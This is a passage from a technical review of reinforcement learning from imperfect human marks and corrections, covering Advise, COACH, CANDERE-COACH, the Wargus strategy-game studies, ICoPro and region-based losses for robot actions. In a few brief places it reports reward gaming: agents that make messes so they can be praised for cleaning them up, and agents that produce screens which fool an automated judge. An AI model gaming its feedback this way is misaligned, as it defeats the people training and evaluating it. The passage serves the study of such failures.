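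On a scale where 0 is the learner's score without feedback and 1 is the maximum possible, Advise scored 0.77 on Pac-Man and 0.45 on Frogger when the teacher commented on every action and was always right. The best of three methods that convert marks into numerical rewards scored 0.58 on Pac-Man and 0.16 on Frogger. When the teacher commented on half of the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise scored 0.13 on Pac-Man, below the 0.25 of the best of the other methods, and 0.22 on Frogger, above their best score of 0.09.

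The researchers also gave Advise wrong values of C when the true value was 0.8. Assuming 0.55 made the marks nearly useless, as expected, since four good marks then give a probability of only 0.69 that an action is right. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in both games, but the researchers warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse final policy, especially when marks are rare. In that case, there are too few correct marks to outweigh a mistaken one.

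Advise needs several marks on the same action in the same state, which rarely happens in a game like Wargus, where unit positions and health almost never repeat exactly. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, instead trains a neural network on all the marks. The network treats the true quality of an action as a hidden variable behind the user's marks, so marks in similar states can support or contradict each other. In simulations, this method matched or beat the alternatives on average.

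### How often people are wrong

Researchers choose the error rate of a simulated teacher. Useful measurements of real people's error rates come from *complementary labels*, which name a class that an image does not belong to. Like a bad mark, such a label rules out one option and leaves the rest open.

In *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) collected these labels from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using images whose true classes were known. For each image, a worker saw four classes drawn at random and picked one that didn't fit. On the two sets of images with ten classes, 3.93% and 5.19% of the labels were wrong, compared with 2.80% and 3.21% on the two sets with twenty classes. These are shares of labels, so they correspond to ε− without conversion.

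With ten classes, a worker who picks at random is wrong only 10% of the time, so an error rate of 4% is not as low as it sounds. At 3.93%, workers named the true class about 37% as often as the average wrong class. A "not a cat" label is therefore much weaker evidence than an error-free one, which would rule out cats.

An image classifier trained with a standard method reached 64% accuracy on artificial labels that were error-free and evenly spread over the classes an image did not belong to, but only 35% on the workers' labels. Removing the workers' incorrect labels brought accuracy close to that on the artificial labels, so Wang, Mai and colleagues attribute most of the gap to labelling errors.

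Information about how often workers gave each label for each true class also raised the method's accuracy. Accuracy rose from 35% to 38% with ten classes, and from 8% to 20% with twenty, close to the 22% that the method reached on artificial labels. This supports modelling errors rather than assuming there are none. But the researchers calculated these frequencies from the true classes, which a designer with only a user's marks cannot do.

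The workers' choices were also skewed. In one set of images they preferred "not an airplane" or "not an automobile". In another they preferred "pizza" and "torch" to less familiar words such as "cardigan" and "alp". *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026) puts the imbalance ratio for the first set at about 1.56, where 1 would mean all labels were equally common. When Wang, Mai and colleagues added similar amounts of error to evenly spread labels, accuracy was about the same as with the skewed ones. The skew itself therefore had little effect on accuracy, although it made some methods overfit.

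This does not show that a slanted standard is harmless. The skew affected which true statements the workers chose to make, since "not a pizza" is correct for nearly every image, whereas a user with a slanted standard makes false statements about which actions work.

### Errors on clear cases and errors on near-ties

A single error rate counts all mistakes equally, but confusing target 2 with a slightly worse target matters less than approving an attack on a friendly soldier. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) tests how much this difference matters, using comparisons instead of marks. Eight attempts at a task start from the same state, and at each time step the algorithm learns, for every pair of attempts still running, which one did better from then on. It makes an action more likely if the attempt containing it won most of its comparisons at that step.

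In Lunar Lander, a simulated moon landing, Yu reversed about 25% of the comparisons in different patterns. The table gives average final scores over ten runs. The critic in the last column is a second network that predicts each comparison from the two states alone, and the algorithm subtracts the critic's prediction from the actual result.

| Errors in the comparisons | Score without a critic | Score with a critic |
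| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 262 | 258 |
| Independent of how close the comparison is | 70 | 259 |
| Concentrated on near-ties | 258 | 261 |
| In favour of whichever attempt came first | 250 | 263 |

Independent errors reverse clear comparisons as often as close ones. At an error rate of 25%, they multiply the average update by 1 − 2 × 0.25, or one half. Errors that occur mainly on near-ties leave clear comparisons almost unchanged. Errors that favour the first attempt shown average out as long as the order of presentation doesn't depend on the actions.

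The drop to 70 probably came from random variation around the average update. A critic reduces that variation, and with one the score under independent errors was 259. The halved update can't be the main reason for the drop, because Yu proves that the critic leaves the average update unchanged. The result without a critic also varied widely between runs, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to 149.

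Errors on near-ties are harmless only if the agent also gets clear comparisons. Yu had a language model compare written descriptions of landings, with an added requirement to finish on the left side of the pad. The language model picked the left landing in 98% of test pairs. But an untrained agent crashes nearly every time, so almost all of the early comparisons were between two crashes. With the original descriptions, the agent never learned to land. After Yu added speeds and leg contact to the descriptions, the agent landed in 27% of episodes, compared with 92% when it got error-free comparisons at the same time steps. Even with the added details, the language model was right about only 53% of pairs of similar crashes.

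Human users might have the same trouble marking a beginner's battles, since it is hard to say which of several hopeless moves was acceptable. When users can see clear differences, a designer could set ε− higher for borderline actions than for obviously bad ones.

### Finding the wrong marks

An algorithm can also try to identify individual wrong marks. *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) adds a filter to Deep COACH, a learning method that raises the probability of an action after a good mark and lowers it after a bad one. Before training, a classifier learns from a few dozen error-free marks to predict whether the teacher will approve an action. During training, the algorithm takes a batch of recent marks and ranks them by how well they fit the classifier's predictions. If the error rate is known to be 30%, it keeps the best-fitting 70%. It also reverses some of the worst-fitting marks,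 then trains both the agent and the classifier on the kept and reversed marks.

The researchers tested this with a scripted teacher that approved an action only if it matched an expert policy, and that reversed some of its marks at random. They used three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing on the moon, and finding a key to open a door. They ran each experiment ten times.

With unlimited marks, plain Deep COACH eventually learned to balance the pole even when 40% of the marks were wrong. With limited marks, its performance got worse and it lost skills it had already learned. At 30% wrong marks, CANDERE-COACH beat plain Deep COACH on all three tasks. At 40%, it still did better, but it was unstable at balancing the pole and didn't reach the score of 200 that counts as a successful landing.

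In the pole task with 30% of marks wrong, a version of CANDERE-COACH that filters marks without reversing any started with 25 correct marks. The share of correct marks in its filtered data rose to about 95%. If the classifier did not keep learning during training, this share fell as the agent reached new states. When the initial marks also contained errors, CANDERE-COACH still worked at error rates of 10% and 20% but began to fail at 30%.

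Li and colleagues got these results under favourable conditions, with random errors, a known error rate and no human teachers. This kind of filter targets marks that differ from others in similar situations, so it can also discard or reverse a correct mark on a genuine exception. The experiments also don't show what happens when a user approves several actions, because the scripted teacher rejects everything except the expert's choice.

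### An automated judge as a noisy channel

Error rates are easier to measure when the marks come from software instead of a person. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) train an agent that operates a desktop computer. At the end of each task, a vision-language model judges from the final screen whether the agent succeeded. The researchers set aside a third of their own tasks to check these verdicts against correct answers.

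They write e+ for the chance that the judge rejects a success and e− for the chance that it accepts a failure. Both are flip rates, unlike ε+ and ε−. If r is the verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure, the corrected reward is

(r − e−) / (1 − e+ − e−)

This averages 1 after a real success and 0 after a real failure. It requires e+ and e− to add up to less than one, so that the judge does better than chance.

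In the Linux figures, the judge accepted 24.9% of all runs correctly and 12.3% wrongly, and rejected 36.0% correctly and 26.9% wrongly. It therefore rejected about 0.52 of the successful runs (e+) and accepted about 0.25 of the failed ones (e−), while 0.33 of its acceptances (ε+) and 0.43 of its rejections (ε−) were wrong. The corrected reward is 3.3 when the judge accepts a run and −1.1 when it rejects one. Both rewards move further from zero as the judge gets weaker, so the correction removes the average error but amplifies the random variation.

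The table gives success rates on a standard test for each operating system, with a separate agent trained for each.

| Reward used in training | macOS | Windows | Linux |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Judge's verdict | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected reward | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

It is unclear why the correction helped. For a single agent with fixed error rates, it only multiplies every reward by one constant and subtracts another. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that this does not affect this kind of training on average, though it can affect stability. The correction added 1.4 to 8.5 percentage points for separate agents but only 1.4 to 2.0 when one agent learned all three systems, where it should matter more because the judge's error rates differ between systems. Some of the gain may be due to chance, since the researchers give no margins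 of error, and some may be due to the larger rewards acting like a bigger step size.

(The expected any-label loss behaves differently because it takes a logarithm. In the twenty states, allowing for error changed the best policy itself, from 0.9 to 1.)

Knowing a judge's average error rates also isn't enough to correct its marks if it consistently marks one kind of failure as success. If some failed tasks leave a screen that makes the task look finished, the agent gets a high reward for producing such screens. Sumyk and Kosovan say that their judge may overestimate success because of superficial visual cues, and that its error rates may change as the agent improves.

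### Marks that depend on how the agent has been doing

People's marks also vary with the learner's current policy, which is neither random error nor a fixed bias. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Each worker learned that the dog was already "bad" (it walked straight through the green squares), "alright" (it took a detour around them) or "good" (it took the shortest permitted route).

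The researchers had programmed all of the dog's moves in advance. It behaved according to its description for two rounds, and in the third round every dog took the detour. The workers rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. Their ratings of the first step in the third round, which was the same step for every dog, depended on what they had seen before:

| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
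| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Workers tended to reward the detour when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. Ratings for the formerly bad dogs differed significantly from those for the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. The experiment is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but it covers only one step of one simple task, and the experimenters made the contrast obvious by telling the workers how well each dog was trained.

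If real users do the same, a good mark can mean "better than usual" rather than "among the best". Suppose the shortest route is worth 10 points, the detour 6 and the walk through the green squares 0. For an agent that nearly always walks through the green squares, the detour is 6 points better than usual. Once the agent nearly always takes the shortest route, the detour is 4 points worse than usual. The *advantage* of an action expresses this difference:

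A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the expected long-run reward after an action, and V is its average under the current policy. As the agent adopts the shortest route, that route's advantage, Q − V, falls to zero. This would explain why trainers praise a skill less and less once the agent has mastered it, although MacGlashan and colleagues note that tiredness could also explain it.

Their algorithm, *COACH* (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the user's feedback f directly as an estimate of the advantage. After each rated action it changes the policy's weights by

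α × f × ∇log π(a|s)

where α is the step size and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction that increases the action's log-probability fastest. If f really equals the advantage on average, the algorithm converges to a policy that no small change can improve. It also converges if f equals Q, or Q minus any amount that is the same for every action in the state. A trainer therefore doesn't have to judge the agent's usual performance accurately, as long as the same error applies to all of the actions.

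The expected any-label loss also compares each action with the current average, in the factor w(a) − E, but there the algorithm makes the comparison. The marks should only indicate whether an action is in O(s). If the user marked the detour good when the agent was bad, the detour stays in c+ after the agent has learned the shortest route. Judah and colleagues keep the marks from all earlier sessions in the training data, so an outdated mark counts as much as a new one. COACH avoids this by applying each mark when it arrives. But each mark moves the policy only slightly, so this makes poor use of the marks when users leave only a few dozen. A compromise would be to keep old marks but gradually reduce their weight, or to tell users explicitly to mark an action good only if no better one was available.

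Live marks also consistently arrive late, because people respond about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds, so a mark arrives between 6 and 24 decisions late. Their real-time algorithm assigns each mark to earlier decisions, using a fixed delay and a fading record of past actions. Marking a paused recording avoids this timing error.

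### A tilt towards praise

Another common bias is a preference for good marks over bad ones. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents that treated human feedback as a reward to maximise often fell into positive reward cycles. An agent in such a cycle might make messes to be rewarded for cleaning them up. The any-label loss gives a policy no such incentive, because it doesn't add up marks over time.

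The tilt still makes good marks less reliable. Suppose 30% of the judged actions are acceptable, and the user approves 98% of these but also 30% of the others. By the conversion formulas, ε+ is 0.42 and ε− is 0.01, so bad marks are far more reliable than good ones. A designer who assumes equal error rates would trust the good marks too much. But if the designer knows these rates, the user model can represent the tilt, as long as the user is equally generous towards every kind of unacceptable action.

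### Why more marks don't remove a shared slant

Systematic bias in how users mark particular actions is harder to correct than random error. Suppose users mark one action many times and the designer accepts the majority's mark. The table shows how often the majority is wrong when each mark has a 70% chance of being right, and when it has a 40% chance because users tend to misjudge this kind of action.

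| Number of marks | Majority wrong, each mark 70% likely to be right | Majority wrong, each mark 40% likely to be right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 5 | 16% | 68% |
| 25 | 2% | 85% |
| 101 | below 0.01% | 98% |

More marks make the majority more reliable in one case and less reliable in the other. For numerical ratings, if each rating is the true value plus a shared slant b and an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the average of n ratings has an expected squared error of

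b² + σ²/n

The second term shrinks as n grows, and the first stays the same.

The designer may not notice the bias, because users who are right only 40% of the time about one kind of action can still be right 80% of the time overall. Suppose the designer sets C, the assumed accuracy of the marks, to 0.8, and 25 users give a poor attack 15 good marks and 10 bad ones. The difference Δ is 5, and the Advise rule estimates a 99.9% probability that the attack is acceptable. Filters such as CANDERE-COACH may worsen the bias, because the users who judge the action correctly are in the minority and look like the source of the errors.

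Pooling marks from users with different slants can help if the slants cancel out, but it can also produce a standard that suits nobody. If half the users want a robot to walk fast and the other half want it to walk gently, their pooled marks look like random error. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts users into a fixed number of groups to separate disagreement from error. Each group has its own model of what its members approve of. The algorithm assigns each user to the group whose model best fits that user's marks, retrains the models, and repeats. In retraining each model, it also gives a small weight to users outside the group so that a small group's model doesn't overfit.

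In simulated walking and running tasks, Kim and colleagues report that this approach worked better for users overall than either one shared policy or a separate policy for each user, even with random errors added to the marks. Random errors average out within a group without erasing the differences between groups. But a bias that every member of a group shares becomes part of that group's standard, whether it is a harmless taste or a mistake about what works. Telling a taste from a mistake requires evidence other than the marks, such as whether the agent wins its battles, or whether people who like a chatbot's flattery are better off for following its advice.

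## Combining marks with practice: the strategy-game experiments

In Wargus, the agent can use the outcomes of battles to correct for a user's mistaken marks. Judah and colleagues therefore alternated between two stages. In the first, the user marks a recorded battle. In the second, the agent fights battles on its own and updates its policy from both the marks and the battle results.

### One objective from two kinds of data

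After each practice stage the agent holds a set of marks C and a set of recorded battles T. Judah and colleagues choose the policy weights θ that maximise

J(θ) = λU(θ, T) − (1 − λ)L(θ, C)

L is the expected any-label loss, and U estimates the total reward the policy would earn in a battle. The agent learns only from marks when λ = 0 and only from practice when λ = 1.

The recorded battles come from earlier policies, so a plain average of their rewards says nothing about a new one. *Importance weighting* corrects for this by giving each battle the weight

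w = (probability of the battle under the new policy) / (probability under the policy that fought it)

Both probabilities contain the same unknown factors for how the game responds to each action. These cancel, which leaves only the two policies' probabilities for the actions taken. U is then the weighted average of the rewards R:

U = Σ wⱼRⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Suppose the agent has recorded two battles with rewards of −100 and 50, and a new policy is half as likely as the old one to produce the first and twice as likely to produce the second. Then U is (0.5 × (−100) + 2 × 50)/2.5 = 20, while the unweighted average of the two rewards is −25.

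The gradient of U is

Σⱼ (wⱼ / Σ w) × (Rⱼ − U) × ∇log p(Tⱼ)

where p(Tⱼ) is the new policy's probability of producing battle j. Training makes every action in a better-than-average battle more likely, including the blunders, and every action in a worse one less likely. A mark is more precise, because it concerns one action in one state.

U is unreliable for policies that differ much from the earlier ones. If a battle contains 100 choices and the new policy makes each of them 10% more likely, the battle's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or almost 14,000, so it can dominate the average. Because U is a weighted average, it also can't exceed the best recorded reward, so an agent that has only lost has no estimate of what winning is worth. The paper calls U unbiased, but dividing by the sum of the weights introduces a bias when there are few battles. For example, with a single recorded battle, U equals that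 battle's reward for every policy.

### Choosing λ by running the policies

λ = 0.5 does not give marks and practice equal influence. Doubling every reward in the game leaves the best strategy unchanged but doubles the weight of practice. L is a sum over marked states, so its influence grows as marks accumulate, while U is an average and doesn't grow with the number of battles. An earlier method by Rosenstein and Barto changed the balance on a preset schedule, but Judah and colleagues found that the best λ varied too much between users, domains and data quality for a schedule to work.

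They instead train a separate policy for each of 11 values of λ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, run each one in several battles, and keep the policy with the highest average reward. This limits the harm from bad advice, whether it comes from systematic bias or careless mistakes. If a user has marked most of the good attacks bad, the policies that follow the marks lose their test battles, and the agent keeps one that relies on practice.

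This safeguard needs a sound reward and accurate estimates of it. If the user wants the soldiers to protect a wounded comrade but the reward gives no credit for it, the test battles will favour policies that ignore the user's marks on that behaviour. If all 11 policies are equally good and the error in each estimated reward has a standard deviation of 20 points, the policy with the highest estimate will look about 32 points better than it is, and its λ will be arbitrary.

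### Replaying four users' marks

Every 20 game cycles, each of the agent's five soldiers chose one of ten targets. The soldiers shared one policy with 27 features and pooled their experience. The experiments used the error-free user model with δ = 0.5 and two maps that differed only in where the units started.

Judah and colleagues first ran simulations with marks that users had given in the live study. For each map they picked the users who had done best and worst with the combined system. They trained agents on a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of each user's marks, with up to 100 practice battles, and averaged five runs. The score is positive for a win and negative for a loss, and its size reflects the winning side's remaining hit points.

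| User | Map | Total marks | Half the marks, no practice | Half the marks, 100 battles | All marks, no practice | All marks, 100 battles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 33 | −33.0 | 99.4 | 160.0 | 161.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 115 | −86.0 | −9.0 | −96.0 | 92.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 36 | −123.0 | −0.4 | 21.0 | 87.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 91 | −160.0 | 53.6 | 64.0 | 118.8 |

After 100 battles, practice alone scored −79.2 on map 1 and −33.7 on map 2. After 500, it scored only −7.4 and about 12. For three of the four users, training on the full set of marks alone scored higher than 500 battles of practice alone. For User 3, the marks alone led to a clear loss, but adding practice led to a clear win.

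The number of marks was a poor guide to their value. The agent trained on User 4's 33 marks scored 160.0, and practice added almost nothing, while the agent trained on User 3's 115 marks lost the battle by 96.0. Without practice, User 3's agent scored −86.0 with half of the marks and −130.0 with three-quarters of them. Judah and colleagues suggest that the added marks included mistakes. The loss function could not discount these mistakes because both error rates were set to zero, but after 20 practice battles the agent with more marks scored higher.

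Choosing λ by test battles doesn't always prevent harm. With a quarter of User 2's marks, about 23, the agent scored −83.0 after 100 battles, well below the −33.7 it reached with no marks. λ = 1 was always a candidate, so a perfect selection should have done about as well as practice alone. Noisy estimates may have led the agent to keep the wrong policy. Marks also affect which policy fights the practice battles, so a bad early choice can leave the agent with less useful recordings.

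The scores somewhat overstate performance because each is the estimate for the best policy found so far. Judah and colleagues report that their conclusions hold if they use the latest policy instead.

### Ten users at the keyboard

In the live study, ten people who didn't know the system, six of them with a computer-science background, each taught two agents on different maps. One agent learned from marks alone for 30 minutes. The other used the combined system for 60 minutes, because users had to wait through practice stages of 3 to 7 minutes. The table shows how many users reached each score.

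| Score reached | Map 1, marks alone | Map 1, combined | Map 2, marks alone | Map 2, combined | Total, marks alone | Total, combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −50 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 9 | 6 (as printed) |
| 80 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 2 | 2 |

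The strongest result is that every agent taught with marks alone, in half an hour of the user's time, scored higher than unaided practice achieved in 500 battles on the same map.

The comparison between the two taught systems is much weaker. According to the paper's totals, 9 of 10 users reached a score of 50 with marks alone and 6 of 10 with the combined system. But the paper's figures for the two maps add up to 8 for the combined system, and its text matches them, so the 6 is probably a misprint. Even a gap of 9 to 6 could easily be chance, since a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 30% of the time if the systems were equally good and the twenty sessions independent. The paper also says that more users reached 100 with marks alone, but its table shows two users for each system.

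What needs explaining, then, is why practice brought no visible benefit, when it had helped in the simulations.

### Why practice didn't help the live users

Judah and colleagues think the waiting discouraged users. With marks alone, users saw the effect of their marks almost at once, and the researchers believe this led users to give more, and possibly better, marks. Most users gave the marks-only system nearly twice as many marks, although the combined system's extra half hour was meant to even out the numbers.

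The simulations support the idea that having fewer marks hurt performance. For three of the four users, half the marks plus 100 practice battles scored lower than all the marks with no practice. Practice made up for the missing half only for User 3. The waiting plausibly caused the shortage, but this is less certain because the evidence comes from questionnaires and from watching the users.

The researchers also saw some practice stages return poor policies that seemed to ignore the user's earlier marks. This frustrated users and may have made their later marks worse. The selection of λ could explain these policies, since the agent largely disregards the marks when λ is near 1. This explanation is a conjecture, because the paper doesn't report which values the agent selected, how often users saw such policies, or whether marks got worse afterwards.

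Judah and colleagues also blame the short practice stages, and a comparison between the two experiments fits this explanation. No live user of the combined system reached 100 on map 1, yet a simulated agent trained on User 4's marks from that map, with no practice, scored 160.0. If those marks came from User 4's session with the combined system, as the paper implies, the live agent did not make full use of the marks it had. User 4 may also have given the most useful marks just before time ran out. The researchers propose a study in which users check in on the agent from time to time instead of waiting for it.

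### What the Wargus study didn't test

Neither experiment compared the expected any-label loss with the naive loss that treats the good marks as the complete acceptable set. The results therefore show that an agent can learn from a few dozen marks with the expected any-label loss, but not whether allowing for unmarked good actions made a difference. A simpler method would count each good mark as +1 and each bad mark as −1, and maximise π(c+) − π(c−). The expected any-label loss at δ = 0.5 already depends on this difference, but through a logarithm.

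Judah and colleagues also didn't try other values of δ, ε+ or ε−, or any other task. Both maps used the same kinds of units, and the researchers don't report whether an agent taught on one map could win on the other. The simulations cover only four of the ten users, chosen because they were extreme, so their average gain from practice may not hold for all ten.

### Corrections and an imperfect reward

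Choosing λ by test battles makes the reward the final measure of success. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, instead assume that the reward and the user are both partly wrong, and hope that they are wrong in different situations. In their method, *ICoPro*, a person watches a short stretch of the agent's behaviour and names a better action for one state, or passes if everything looked fine.

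The agent learns a value Q(s, a) for each action and takes the action with the highest value. If the person names action a*, the *margin loss* in that state is

max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a*)

where m(a) is 0 for a* and 0.05 for every other action. The loss reaches zero only when the named action's value is at least 0.05 above all the others.

Suppose targets 1 to 4 have values of 0.50, 0.48, 0.48 and 0.20, and the user corrects an attack on target 1 to target 2. The loss is 0.55 − 0.48 = 0.07, and a gradient step raises target 2 and lowers target 1. Once target 1 has fallen below target 3, training lowers target 3 as well. So the loss builds in the naive approach's assumption that every unmarked action is worse than the named one. It also does not distinguish target 1, which the user rejected, from target 3, which the user never mentioned.

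The damage is smaller than under the naive logarithmic loss, because the push stops once the gap reaches 0.05. But ICoPro keeps training on the corrections until the agent's top choice matches 98% of them. If a user names target 2 in some states and target 3 in others for no particular reason, the network can reach 98% only by memorising irrelevant differences between the states.

After this first phase, the agent trains on the imperfect reward and the margin loss together, with a fixed weight on each. In states without a correction, ICoPro treats the network's current top-ranked action as if a person had named it. This keeps the policy stable but gives each of those states a single preferred action.

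Jiang and colleagues tested ICoPro mainly with simulated labellers, agents that had already learned the task. Corrections covered at most 1% of the agent's steps. The table gives average scores in seven Atari games with the larger of two correction budgets (2,000 to 16,000 corrections per game). The reward-only agent used Rainbow, a standard algorithm for learning action values.

| Game | Simulated labeller | Reward alone | Corrections alone | ICoPro |
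| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 758 | 1,275 |
| Boxing | 66 | 2 | 21 | 62 |
| Battlezone | 24,485 | 17,058 | 16,020 | 20,030 |
| Frostbite | 5,648 | 2,766 | 3,410 | 4,818 |
| Alien | 2,909 | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 |
| MsPacman | 3,540 | 1,774 | 2,877 | 3,188 |

The combination beat either source alone in six games and tied with corrections alone in Alien. However, the Atari labellers had learned from the same reward that ICoPro used, usually with more than twice as many steps. Their corrections passed on the results of that longer training, so these scores provide little evidence about whether a user can fix a wrong reward.

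A simulated driving task tests that better, because the researchers varied the reward but kept the labeller the same. ICoPro reached roughly the labeller's performance with each of five rewards, while the agent that learned from the reward alone was unstable and often settled on poor driving. A simpler method with the same margin loss, but without the separate first phase or the invented labels, did about as well as ICoPro here. In the driving task and two Atari games, ICoPro also held up when random actions replaced up to about a quarter of the corrections.

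The paper compares ICoPro with an adapted version of a method called PVP, whose loss applies only to marked actions. It pulls the value of the named action towards 1 and that of the rejected action towards −1. The adapted PVP did much worse than ICoPro, scoring at most 13 in Boxing with the larger budget. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed targets, which don't fit the scale of the rewards, so the result doesn't show that pushing down the values of unmarked actions works better.

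With 500 corrections from people and a driving reward that only penalised crashes, ICoPro learned to overtake at high speed and crashed in 22% of runs. An agent trained on the corrections alone was slower and crashed in 41%. In the table-tennis game Pong, ICoPro scored 7.83, while an agent trained on corrections alone scored −11.26.

ICoPro doesn't seem to have a direct successor, but later work develops its two halves separately. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) replaces the single corrected action with a set of desirable ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the imperfect reward and learns a correction to add to it, using people's choices between pairs of runs. Training keeps the correction near zero on pairs that the reward already ranks as the person does. Where the rankings differ, training follows the person's choice, which reverses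 the roles that reward and user had in Wargus. The choice doesn't show whether the preferred run deserved more reward or the other one less.

### How much testing on people counts for

The Wargus study had only ten users, but many related methods have had no outside users at all. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, call this gap alarming. They cite a survey in Muslimani and Taylor (2024), *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, which found that only 22 of 45 studies from 2012 to 2024 on learning from people's preferences had tested their method on anyone other than the authors. Of these 22, only 41% included non-experts, and the 18 that reported a number had a median of 19 participants. The survey describes a related field, since it leaves out work on language models and covers comparisons between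 behaviours rather than marks on single actions. Compared with the studies it covers, the Wargus study is smaller than usual but stands out for including four people without a computing background.

Results with simulated teachers sometimes hold for human ones. Muslimani and Taylor's method performed about as well with 12 human teachers as with a simulated one on a pole-balancing task. Kharyal and colleagues had eight people rate recordings of simulated robots. The participants used from 4 to 12 grades and often rated equally successful runs differently, but agents trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings.

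In both of those studies, though, people judged short clips, and the question was whether their judgements were good enough to learn from. In Wargus, the trouble came from how users reacted to the agent. Replaying their recorded marks couldn't reveal this, because the marks stay the same however long the agent practises or however badly it then plays. ICoPro's simulated labellers have the same limitation, since they never get tired of waiting or annoyed when the agent repeats a corrected mistake.

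## Continuous actions: building the acceptable set from corrections

Wargus and Atari agents choose from a small set of actions, but a robot arm's action is a list of real numbers, such as how far the hand should move along each axis. There are infinitely many such actions, so a user can mark almost none of them.

A policy over real numbers gives probability to regions rather than single points. It might move the hand between 3 and 5 cm to the right with probability 0.3, but the probability of moving it exactly 4 cm is zero. So in Theorem 1, π(c+) and π(c−) are both zero, which means E equals δ for every policy and the agent learns nothing from the marks.

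The usual workaround is to train on the probability *density* at the marked point, which measures how concentrated the policy's probability is around it. But density has no upper limit. If the policy is a bell curve centred on the marked movement with standard deviation σ, the density there is about 0.4/σ, so training can always lower the loss by making the curve narrower. The ideal policy under this loss repeats the marked movement exactly. This is *behaviour cloning*, the imitation of a teacher's actions, and it has the same fault as treating c+ as the whole acceptable set, because it rules out other movements, such as 4.2 cm, that might have been just as good.

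The designer therefore has to decide which nearby actions a mark covers. If a good mark covers a region B+, a bad mark covers a region B−, and the two don't overlap, the formula works again:

E = δ + (1 − ε+ − δ)π(B+) + (ε− − δ)π(B−)

### From a correction to a region

CLIC (Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections), a method from 2025, builds its region from a correction. This is a pair of actions for the same state: the robot's rejected action, a−, and the teacher's replacement, a+. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy*, explain that CLIC doesn't assume a+ is the best action. It assumes only that some part of the region around a+ contains good ones. When the teacher has taken over and shown a complete action, the region is a ball centred on a+:

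‖a − a+‖ ≤ r‖a+ − a−‖

The bars denote distance, and the designer chooses r between 0 and 1. The ball excludes the rejected action as long as r is below 1. At r = 0 it contains only a+, and training on that single action is behaviour cloning. A larger correction gives a larger ball, because a robot that was far off can improve a lot without matching the teacher closely.

Suppose the robot keeps its hand still, and the teacher moves it 4 cm to the right. In coordinates (right, forward), a− is (0, 0) and a+ is (4, 0). With r = 0.5, the ball has a radius of 2 cm.

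Other shapes give a looser region. A *half-space* contains every movement closer to a+ than to a−, which here means every movement more than 2 cm to the right. A *cone* with its tip at a− contains every movement whose direction from a− is within some angle, say 30°, of the correction's direction.

| Movement (right, forward), in cm | In the half-space | In the cone | In the ball |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
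| (5, 1) | yes | yes | yes |
| (12, 0) | yes | yes | no |
| (4, 6) | yes | no | no |
| (1, 0) | no | yes | no |

The right region depends on what the teacher has told the robot. If the teacher only says "further right", the designer made up the 4 cm figure, and the cone is the natural region because it accepts both small and large steps. If the teacher corrects only the sideways movement, the region should allow any forward movement.

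If a movement gets worse the further it is from the single best one, then the half-space contains the best movement exactly when a+ is better than a−. The ball relies on a stronger claim, that the teacher's error is at most r times the length of the correction. For r up to one half, the ball lies entirely inside the half-space, so it rules out every movement the half-space does and many more.

### The loss and its target

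With a region A in place of a list, the any-label loss becomes −log π(A|s), where π(A|s) is the probability that the robot's next action falls in A. That probability is an integral, which is hard to compute when actions have many dimensions. CLIC instead trains the policy towards a target distribution, which SDP, the method of Li and colleagues, defines by reweighting the current policy:

π_target(a|s) = w(a)π(a|s) / E

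In SDP, w(a) is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, but a designer could use values in between for actions near the edge. Dividing by E, the policy's average of w(a), makes the target's probabilities add up to one. Training reduces the *KL divergence* from the target to the policy, which is the average of log(π_target/π) over actions drawn from the target.

This gives the same gradient as the expected any-label loss. To see why, hold the target fixed, so that only the log π part of the divergence changes with the weights. Writing sums for integrals and leaving out s, the gradient of the divergence is

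−Σ π_target(a) ∇log π(a)

= −Σ w(a)π(a) ∇log π(a) / E

= −Σ w(a) ∇π(a) / E

= −∇log E

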